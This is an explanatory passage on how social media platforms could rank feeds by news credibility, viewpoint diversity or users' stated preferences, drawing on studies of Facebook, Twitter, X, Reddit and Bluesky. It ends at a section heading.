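In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) followed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to February 2025. They lacked view counts for the whole period, so they used reactions as a proxy. For comparison, they collected posts by 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the NFL.

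Reactions to a typical news post fell from about 2,400 in the year before the change to about 520 in the second half of 2023 and early 2024, a drop of 78%. News organisations hadn't posted less, and reactions to the other pages rose. Talaga and colleagues also found no matching fall in visits to the outlets' own websites. These comparisons are strong evidence that Facebook's ranking caused most of the decline, though Meta made several changes close together and the study can't fully separate their effects.

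Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. They also had the most to lose, averaging 2,924 reactions per post over the whole period, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets. During the reduction, high-, medium- and low-quality outlets all fell to similarly low levels. "Low quality" is relative, because the researchers used existing ratings to divide the 40 outlets into three groups of roughly equal size.

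Reducing all news can look successful when measured by misinformation exposure. Suppose a user sees 90 reliable news stories and 10 misleading ones each week, and a broad reduction removes 80% of the reliable stories and 90% of the misleading ones. She now sees 18 reliable stories and one misleading one. Her misinformation exposure has fallen by 90%, and the misleading share of her news has fallen from 10% to about 5%. But she has also lost 72 reliable stories, compared with nine misleading ones. A feed with no news at all would have the lowest possible misinformation exposure.

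Meta's policy shows that a ranker can suppress poor sources while also taking most of the audience away from good ones, although the policy was meant to reduce political content in general and didn't test misinformation exposure as a ranking target. Restoring news from good sources may not be enough to repair the damage, since the Add News ranker did not help people tell true headlines from false ones.

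When Meta ended the policy, average reactions to news posts nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193, and the gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets. The data end on 13 February 2025, a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, so the rebound may partly reflect an unusually eventful month.

### The end of fact-checking in the United States

Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States in April 2025 and replaced them with its own version of Community Notes. In March 2026 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, judged the notes an inadequate substitute. UTS reports that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States and expect that exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably.

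The change removed both the remedy and the means of measuring the problem. Without fact-checkers' verdicts, Meta can't identify repeat offenders in the United States by the 2020 definition, and a count based on that definition would fall even if falsehoods became more common. Researchers could compare exposure in 2026 with the 2020 figure only by using ratings that don't depend on Meta, such as NewsGuard's.

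### What the ratings miss

Fact-checkers published only about 300 checks in the United States in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Anything that neither the checkers nor the software caught counted as trustworthy.

Fact-checking misses a great deal of misleading content because that content isn't false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook posts about Covid vaccines and estimated that misleading content fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the content they did flag. Iyer (2024) summarises the research in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*.

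Audience size can produce a ratio like that. Suppose a fabricated story reaches 10,000 people and puts one in 100 of them off a vaccine, for a total of 100 people. An accurate report that a healthy man died shortly after his injection, without giving the cause, might put off only one reader in 1,000, but if five million people see it, the total is 5,000. A ranker that minimised views of flagged posts would demote the fabrication and could well promote the report, especially if it came from a highly rated newspaper.

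Lists of bad sources also go out of date. *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018) found that Facebook interactions with a list of false-news sites fell by more than half after the 2016 election, while shares on Twitter kept rising. Facebook's efforts may have helped, but part of the fall may have come from new sites missing from the list and from publishers changing their domain names. A publisher that moves to an unlisted domain lowers the platform's measured exposure even if it publishes the same stories.

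Readers can also return to misinformation after a platform removes some of it, which a count of removed posts would not show. After Facebook removed anti-vaccine posts, engagement on the remaining anti-vaccine pages repeatedly returned to its earlier trend, and engagement in groups rose 52% above it, according to *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022).

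If a high rating brought more readers, publishers would have a reason to look reliable. NewsGuard, for example, considers whether a site names its owners and writers and whether it corrects errors. These are useful signs, but a dishonest site can quickly add a staff page and a few trivial corrections. It can also publish mostly accurate agency reports and slip in a misleading story at an important moment.

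Penalizing misinformation also carries political risk. In the 2020 data, outlets with conservative audiences posted a higher share of stories that fact-checkers rated false, so even a fair penalty would have affected the American right more and looked biased to many of the people it affected. A former News Feed employee told Mother Jones (2020) that after accusations of liberal bias in 2016, staff understood they couldn't make a ranking change that would hurt the right-wing site Breitbart, "even if that change would make the News Feed better". This is one person's account, but the temptation is obvious for any company that needs the goodwill of the party in power. Errors can hurt other groups too. The leaked documents that Gizmodo published include one employee's warning that demotions and other restrictions fell disproportionately on content about Palestine, and a 2021 note that some demotions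 were inaccurate partly because they relied on web addresses.

### The case for rating sources

Defenders of source ratings can point out that most of a post's spread may happen before a fact-check appears. A source's record is available immediately, and it doesn't depend on how politely the post is written or how many people like it.

The ratings are also less arbitrary than the political fights over them suggest. Talaga and colleagues used scores that combine ratings from NewsGuard, the website Media Bias/Fact Check and fact-checking organisations, and they cite research showing that different sets of ratings largely agree. This agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since they could share a bias, but it makes the choice of rater less important.

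Using credibility ratings in the ranking may work better than showing them to readers, because ranking changes what people see even if they would ignore a label. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports that NewsGuard's labels had little effect on the average quality of people's news and didn't reduce false beliefs.

The best evidence on how much engagement a platform would lose by using this target comes from Reddit. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) studies the site's largest politics community, where people share and argue about news articles. Moehring used Reddit's public code to recalculate each post's ranking score. When one post's score barely overtakes another's, the two swap places even though neither post has changed much, so a jump in comments must come mainly from the new position. Moving from second place to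 first increased a post's comments in the next period by 43.6%.

He then built a model of how users choose what to comment on and simulated other rankings. Personalised engagement ranking widened the gap between users. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, but those who favoured less credible publishers saw and discussed even more articles from those publishers. An average can hide this, because the improvement in some feeds offsets the decline in others.

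Ranking purely for engagement with credible publishers reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise between credibility and engagement reduced them by only 2.0% and raised credible publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain. A platform can therefore get most of the benefit from a moderate weight on credibility. Getting the rest would reduce comments by another 3.0 percentage points.

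This approach also rewards engagement with good sources instead of only penalising bad ones. A feed without news would therefore score badly, which avoids the worst fault of an exposure target. But the figures come from a simulation in one community where every post is a news article and the supply of articles is fixed. They don't include the harm from publishers learning to earn high ratings without deserving them.

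## Viewpoint diversity as a ranking target

A feed of accurate news from reliable publishers can still leave out one side of every argument. Critics have long blamed such feeds, which they call echo chambers or filter bubbles, for political division. The obvious remedy is to show people more posts from the other side. A diversity target would do this whether or not the reader likes those posts, unlike bridging, which promotes only posts that both sides like.

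### Scoring two small feeds

The simplest measure is the cross-cutting share, the percentage of a user's posts that come from the other political side. Facebook (2015) calculated it for news about politics, world affairs and the economy. Of the stories that people's friends shared, 29.5% cut across ideological lines, compared with 28.5% of those that appeared in people's feeds and 24.9% of those they clicked on.

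Entropy measures how evenly a feed divides among viewpoints. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ are the shares of the feed that express each of k viewpoints, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

H is 0 when every post has the same viewpoint, and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all the viewpoints have equal shares. For a feed with eight liberal posts and two conservative ones, H = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72. Suppose a liberal user could have either of these invented feeds:

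| Feed | Ten posts about rent control | Cross-cutting share | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Eight liberals explain why tenants need it, and two conservatives explain why they think it discourages building | 20% | 0.72 |
| B | Five liberals call conservatives fascists, and five conservatives call liberals traitors | 50% | 1.00 |

Feed B scores higher on both measures, although nobody would learn anything about rents from it. Dividing the viewpoints into four categories, from far left to far right, doesn't help. Feed A still scores 0.72 and feed B 1.00, because the formula doesn't account for which viewpoints are extreme. A feed would get the highest possible score, 2, by giving each category a quarter of the space, including the far left and the far right.

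A commercial ranker could easily drift from feed A towards feed B. If half of the posts shown to the user must be conservative but the ranker otherwise maximises engagement, it will select the conservative posts she is most likely to react to. An insult to liberals may well get more replies from her than a point about building costs.

The two measures also give their highest scores to different feeds. The cross-cutting share is highest when every post comes from the other side, which would recreate that side's echo chamber. Entropy is highest when the posts are evenly split, but it ignores the reader's own views, so a liberal with eight conservative posts in a feed of ten gets the same 0.72 as a liberal with two.

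### Whose viewpoint a post has

Platforms usually infer a post's viewpoint from its source. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) used Facebook's software predictions of each user's politics, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score was the average for the people who followed it or shared its posts. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

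When posts are classified by the politics of the person who shared them, a conservative cousin's baby photo counts as cross-cutting content for a liberal. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, so a ranker could raise the cross-cutting share substantially without showing anyone an opposing argument.

Labelling whole websites causes a different error. If liberals watch one YouTube video and conservatives watch another, an analysis by website counts both groups as using the same source, even though they watched nothing in common. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, an essay by one of the researchers behind Facebook's 2015 figures, shows that the unit of analysis can change the result. In data from 2020, Facebook's ranking seemed to separate liberal and conservative audiences further when researchers counted by website, but made no difference on average when they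 counted by individual link. A diversity ranker that treated YouTube as a balanced source could fill a feed with one-sided videos and still meet its target.

### Following opposing newspapers or opposing politicians

In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy suggested up to four news outlets for American Facebook users to follow. Some participants received suggestions from the opposing political side. Conservatives in that group, for example, could follow HuffPost, MSNBC, The New York Times and Slate. About half accepted at least one outlet. Over two weeks, people in the group saw 31 extra posts from opposing outlets, while an ordinary feed contained about 2,300 posts.

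Two months later, the offer had narrowed the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and the other one by about 0.6 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Among those who accepted, the estimated effect was about 1 degree. Participants' political opinions didn't measurably change. Levy calculated that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the gap by about 4 degrees, but this assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in the feed.

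In a 2018 Twitter study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Republicans' policy views became more conservative. Democrats' views became slightly more liberal, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

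The results conflict less than they seem to, because Levy found a fall in dislike of the other party, and Bail found a rise in disagreement with its policies. A Republican can think better of Democrats while moving further from their position on taxes. Still, Bail's Republicans changed their opinions and Levy's participants didn't. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy's participants followed news outlets. A newspaper report usually contains some information a reader from the other side can accept, whereas a politician's tweet is often an attack on that reader's party. Levy's participants also chose whether to follow the outlets, while Bail's had a financial reason to keep reading an account they may have hated, and that account sent them far more material than the outlets sent Levy's participants.

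Neither experiment varied these features separately, so nobody knows which one mattered most. A ranker that maximised the cross-cutting share would not account for any of them, because an article and an attack each count as one opposing post.

### Less from people's own side

Nyhan and colleagues increased diversity by lowering the ranking of everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups. They did this for about half of 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election, using the strongest penalty that wouldn't leave some people with nearly empty feeds. The entropy figures in the last row are calculated from the averages above them.

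| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.58) | 1.46 | 1.58 |

Most of the space went to sources on neither side, because people follow few opponents and the ranker had little opposing material to promote. Yet the average feed came close to the maximum entropy for three categories. The ordinary feed was already at 92% of that maximum, even though a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. As with misinformation, the average can look healthy even when a minority of users have very lopsided feeds.

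The change also slightly reduced uncivil posts, from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, and posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, from 0.76% to 0.55%. But it had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one Levy found on affective polarization, which was about 0.03 standard deviations among everyone who received the offer. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that showing people more from their own side might still do harm, though for ethical reasons they didn't test this.

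Time spent on Facebook didn't change significantly, which should make the target easier for a company to accept. But participants became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing one. A ranker trained on this behaviour would move like-minded posts back up the feed, so a platform would have to give the diversity term enough weight to offset the ranker's engagement predictions.

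### What a chronological feed changed

A chronological feed has no diversity target, but it removes the ranking that critics blame for narrowing what people see. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested one during the same election in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA, 2023). The percentages below, from Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, compare the chronological feed with the platforms' ranked one.

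| Share of the feed | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political content | Up 15.2% | Up 4.8% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 68.8% | Up 22.1% |
| Uncivil content | Down 43% | No decrease |
| Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences | Up | No figure |

These are relative changes. On Facebook, untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. A platform that judged the two feeds by civility would therefore choose a different one than a platform that judged them by source reliability.

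Different measures of diversity can give opposite results. Iyer reports that the chronological feed reduced like-minded content on Facebook from 53.7% to 48.1% and opposing content from 20.7% to 18.7%. The feed therefore became less diverse by cross-cutting share, which counts only opposing content, but more diverse by entropy, which rose from 1.46 to 1.49 if all other content is treated as a third category.

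It also matters whether a platform measures a type of post by its share of the feed or by the number people see. People with the chronological feed used Facebook about a fifth less, so if they scrolled at the same speed as before, they saw only about a third more untrustworthy posts there and slightly fewer political posts.

The figure for untrustworthy sources has another problem. Meta introduced its 63 emergency changes during the experiment, altering the ranked feed used as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the study didn't report this. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the ranked feed fell by about 24% after the election. If the changes had lowered the comparison figure by 24% for the whole experiment, the chronological feed's excess without them would have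 been about 28% instead of 68.8%. The changes covered only part of the period, so the true figure is probably in between. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that they define untrustworthy news differently from the experiment. Ranking may still have protected people from unreliable sources in normal times, but probably less than the published result suggests.

The same measures were in force during Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, but they affect that comparison less because both groups had a ranked feed.

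The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, political knowledge or views on issues. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which reports the ten-day experiment on X, argues that changes like this are too diffuse because they alter the whole feed and only incidentally affect the posts that make people dislike their opponents.

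Earlier ranking also continues to affect a chronological feed, because it influences whom people follow. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, users of the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. A diversity target that left those follows in place would have to offset their effect every day.

### Turning down the loudest users

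William Brady and colleagues aimed for a feed that represents the people on a site, rather than one that balances two parties. If 5% of users write half the posts, a chronological feed gives them about half the space, and a newcomer could easily mistake their opinions for everyone's.

The team tested its "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky, a service similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds. It randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to use that feed, an engagement-ranked feed or a chronological feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Users of the engagement feed came to think that people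 in their network were more hostile to the other party.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. The diversified feed didn't significantly change how hostile people thought their network was, according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. None of the feeds detectably changed how extreme participants' opinions on issues were.

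Accounts of the experiment's design differ. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, says the feed downranked overactive accounts without judging content. But Northwestern's announcement says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely, and the summary lists the same filters. If the announcement and summary are right, the experiment tested a civility score together with a limit on extreme users, so better representation alone can't be credited with the fall in toxicity.

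Representation and civility can also conflict. Kellogg Insight reports that people with the engagement feed underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, perhaps because they saw so many users objecting to such posts. (Northwestern's announcement reports the opposite, but the summary agrees with Kellogg Insight.) With a more accurate feed, these people would learn that others mind rudeness less than they had thought, which might encourage some of them to be ruder.

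The strongest argument for limiting the loudest users' influence is that only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement. A ranker that adds up everyone's reactions therefore gets most of its data on toxic posts from a small minority. However, Bluesky's users lean left, so a feed that represented them accurately would contain few conservatives and would score badly on cross-cutting share for a liberal reader.

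### A simulation of everyone's feed

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 to estimate what would happen if everyone's feed changed. The model simulates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and then whether the user retweets them. What users see depends on what similar users have retweeted and how often each account posts. The chance of a retweet depends on the user's behaviour in the previous month.

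Separating the two stages lets the researchers change the ranking without changing users' habits, or the reverse. They measured attention diversity by how evenly a user's retweets spread across accounts, on a scale that reaches 1 when every account gets the same number. They measured segregation by modularity, which is high when accounts fall into clusters whose audiences hardly overlap. All figures below are averages from simulations that apply the change to every user.

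| Simulated change | Monthly retweets per user | Attention diversity | Segregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Videos teaching people to recognise manipulation | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Ranking with more weight on dissimilar users and less on how often an account posts | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

In the model, changing what people see increases diversity more than changing how they respond. The ranking in the last row improves all three measures, but it improves diversity and segregation only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed does.

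No field experiment has tested these effects on diversity and segregation. In 54 of 55 months, the model described users' retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, but that doesn't show it can predict how users would respond to a feed nobody had. The model also doesn't allow users to retweet an account they hadn't retweeted the month before. The simulated chronological feed therefore can't introduce anyone to a new opponent, and its gain in diversity comes from spreading attention more evenly over familiar accounts. Someone who retweets ten politicians from one party scores higher on diversity than someone who retweets one politician from each of two parties.

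### What diversity is for

People who want diverse feeds often want them for different reasons. One is informed choice, which requires voters to see the main arguments before they decide. One clear case against rent control may be enough for that, and a fifth post repeating it adds nothing. The right test for this aim is what people know, which entropy and the share of cross-cutting posts don't measure.

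Others hope that contact with opponents will make people more tolerant. Levy's result partly supports this, but Bail's suggests that it matters a great deal which opponents people see. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker was designed to show people untypical opponents, but it had no significant effect on polarization. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that the right metric depends on a platform's purpose. For sites meant for political discussion, it recommends showing less content that is strongly partisan and more that is popular on both sides. Such a feed could easily be less diverse, as measured by entropy, than the one it replaced.

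Brady aims for representation, which requires giving each view a share of the feed proportional to the number of people who hold it. A group that makes up 2% of the population would then get 2% of the feed, which may be too little for anyone else to learn what its members think.

A platform can write any of these choices into the formula by setting a target share q for each viewpoint and measuring how far the feed departs from the targets:

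D = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + … + pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)

D is 0 when the feed matches the targets exactly. Maximising entropy gives the same result as minimising D with equal targets, so a platform that maximises entropy has decided that all viewpoints deserve the same space, however few people hold them.

On factual questions, giving each side equal space produces false balance, the impression that experts are divided when they mostly agree. Suppose 97 doctors in 100 say a vaccine is safe and three say it isn't. A feed that reflects this split has an entropy of 0.19, while one that gives each side half the posts scores the maximum of 1. Setting the targets by expert opinion would correct this, but only for the factual question. Whether the state should make the vaccine compulsory is partly a question of values, and medical expertise doesn't justify giving one side of that question 97% of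 the feed. Many posts argue about both questions at once, and someone at the platform would have to decide which set of targets applies.

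## Ranking by what users say they value

A platform could avoid choosing targets itself by asking users what they want to see. Researchers call the answers stated preferences, and they often differ from what the same people click on. After adding "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons to Facebook in 2022, Meta found cases of people liking a post and then asking to see fewer similar posts. A ranker that learned only from engagement would have counted the like and shown them more of those posts.

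### How a few answers reach every feed

Users don't want to answer a question about every post, so platforms ask a few users about a few posts. They then train a model to predict a user's answer from what they already know about the user and the post. The ranker can add that prediction to the score of any post, even one that nobody has answered a question about.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Facebook's short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Engineers convert the ratings to yes or no, weight them to correct for the people who don't respond, and use them to train a small model that takes the main ranker's predictions as inputs. When this model predicts a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's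 earlier rule of thumb.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give the formula for a similar system. They work at Meta, and their survey asks how likely the user is to return to the platform for more posts like the one just shown. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, the ranker adjusts the post's score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α.
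- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise it leaves the score alone.

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, for example, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05 and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.10. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 40% of demotions are mistakes, judged against users' survey answers. Videos just below the threshold lose very little, which limits the harm from these mistakes.

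Other platforms have the same difficulty predicting answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, with seven large platforms represented. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relation is roughly linear, showing a user the half of the available posts with the best predicted answers improves the average answer only about a fifth as much as choosing by the user's actual answers would. A ranker can partly make up for this by selecting a smaller share of the posts, since it has hundreds of candidates for a few places.

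### What Twitter users said they wanted

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of preference comes from a study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users for the study. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed.

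Participants read all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each one and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. From the roughly twenty tweets, the researchers then built a third feed of the ten each participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random.

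The next table gives the differences between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations. The last column shows how the stated-preference feed compared with the engagement feed.

| Measure | Engagement feed against chronological | Stated-preference feed against engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | Lower |
| Sadness in the tweets | +0.22 | Lower |
| Anxiety in the tweets | +0.23 | Lower |
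| Partisanship | +0.24 | Lower |
| Authors' hostility to the other side | +0.24 | Lower |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | Lower |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | No significant difference |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 | No significant difference |

In the engagement feed, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. All the differences in the middle column remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The researchers got similar results when they used GPT-4's ratings of the tweets instead of the participants' ratings.

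Participants wanted the tweets Twitter chose slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. If the aim is to show people what they say they want, and the chronological feed is the baseline, engagement ranking narrowly passes the looser test of reward hacking for tweets as a whole but fails it for political tweets.

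Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback. Its feed was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed, which may be why the feed didn't significantly improve how readers felt about their opponents. Engagement ranking, by contrast, increased exposure to the other side, which wrote 16% of the political tweets in the engagement feed and 11% in the chronological feed.

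The researchers found a partial remedy in how they broke ties. Many tweets tie because users can give only three answers (yes, indifferent and no). If a user says yes to 14 of the 20 tweets, the ranker has to leave out four of them. Leaving out hostile ones first, instead of choosing at random, greatly reduced hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the user's own side. The feed still matched stated preferences equally well, because the ranker used hostility only to choose between tweets with the same answer.

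The echo chamber may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Each user had only about twenty, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from political opponents to promote. Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by users' actual answers. A platform would have to rely on weak predictions of those answers, which would probably shrink both the benefits and the side effects. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

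Other research by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. This may be because people are embarrassed, on reflection, to favour their own race but content to favour their own party.

### Facebook asks what is bad for the world

Asking users what they want to see does not measure how posts affect other people. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook tried a broader question in 2020, asking users whether posts in their feeds were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be judged "bad for the world". In experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", engineers trained a model to predict that judgment and demoted posts with a high predicted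 probability of receiving it.

The first version made objectionable posts less visible but reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. The second version left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

Users' answers determined which posts to demote, but the number of sessions determined how strongly to demote them. Suppose a strong demotion removes 20% of the bad posts and reduces sessions by 0.3%, a moderate one removes 12% and reduces sessions by 0.1%, and a weak one removes 5% without reducing sessions. A company that refuses to lose any sessions will launch the weak one, even if most users would prefer the strong one. Sessions are then a guardrail metric, one that a company keeps within a limit without trying to maximise it. If bad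 posts help bring people back, such a limit guarantees that some of those posts stay. Zuckerberg's condition for weakening downstream MSI had the same effect.

A Facebook spokesman disputed this, saying that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to Roose and colleagues had no power to make such decisions. The published account gives no figure for the lost sessions, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss the company refused to accept was large or trivial.

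The question itself may have been selected in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues report that former employees claimed Facebook chose the "good for the world" wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A company can try several innocent-sounding questions until the answers to one support a demotion it already wants to make. The demotion may still be good, but it reflects users' wishes less than it appears to.

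### Short tests and long-term retention

A fall in sessions during a short test may not last. In 2019 Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including those that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were looking at about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

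Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature usually last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company could therefore reject changes that would eventually have made up for an early drop in engagement. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says in Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. Engagement might also have recovered after the "bad for the world" demotion. But people tire of clickbait because it disappoints them, and they may not tire of political fights.

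The workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures raise long-term retention. They were more cautious about surveys. Several platforms had found at least one question whose predicted answers correlated with retention, but other questions had failed, and participants knew of no clear public evidence.

Bakhshi and colleagues have since published results from a 14-day experiment in which their ranker raised sessions per user by 0.030%, or three extra visits in every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. The gain in visits is barely distinguishable from zero, but the ranker removed posts that people disliked without losing visits. They acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish any longer-term value to users.

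They had also compared three questions: whether the user would come back for more posts like this, whether the video was worth their time, and whether it matched their interests. Only the first significantly improved predictions of who would return the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. That makes it useful to the company, but it may be the least useful of the three to a critic of engagement ranking. A woman who reads angry arguments every night and wishes she could stop can truthfully answer that she is "very likely" to come back for more. She is predicting her behaviour, which may have little to do with what she values.

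Meta reports larger effects from its question about interests. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are weak evidence of greater satisfaction, because they come from the kind of survey the model had learned to predict. Violations of the platform's content rules, which the model wasn't trained on, fell by only 0.34%. These are the company's own figures. It says retention also improved but gives no figure for it.

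Leaked Facebook tests that Cunningham and colleagues collected suggest a greater benefit for political posts. Adding predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. Another test ranked posts by the predicted chance that a user would click the small X that removes a post from the feed. This reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised the share of posts that people said led to useful political discussions by 4.3%.

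Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts. That is probably not typical, since companies that send staff to such a workshop are likely to be interested in the subject. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendations as "far from pervasive".

### Feeds ranked by declared values

Questions about single posts reveal little about a person's broader priorities. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) asked people about those priorities directly, using Schwartz's list of 19 values. Epstein and colleagues used the same list to show that X amplified values that didn't match its users' own. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the ranker raises or lowers the post according to how much weight the user gives those values.

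Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of −1. A post about food bank volunteers that fully expresses caring scores 2, and a boast about a promotion scores −1. A post about a volunteer who won an award scores 1 because it expresses both values.

In the first experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about personal values. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and had to say which followed their values and which was X's own. They could tell the difference, but this became harder as they adjusted more values, until the difficulty levelled off. This is probably because a feed ranked by one value has an obvious theme, whereas each post in a feed ranked by six may be there for a different reason.

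The new feeds were almost unrelated to X's order. Across 188 of them, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of posts and −1 when they disagree on every pair. A tau of 0.06 means they agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed that a ranker can follow instructions about values. But recognising a feed is a much easier test than using it every day, and someone who values tradition may not want to read about it that often.

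Users would also have to set the weights. On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts on their posts, 0.72% did, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. So for most people, a feed ranked by declared values would reflect the platform's values, unless the platform asked everyone to fill in a questionnaire when they joined.

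### Wanting reliable news and clicking on something else

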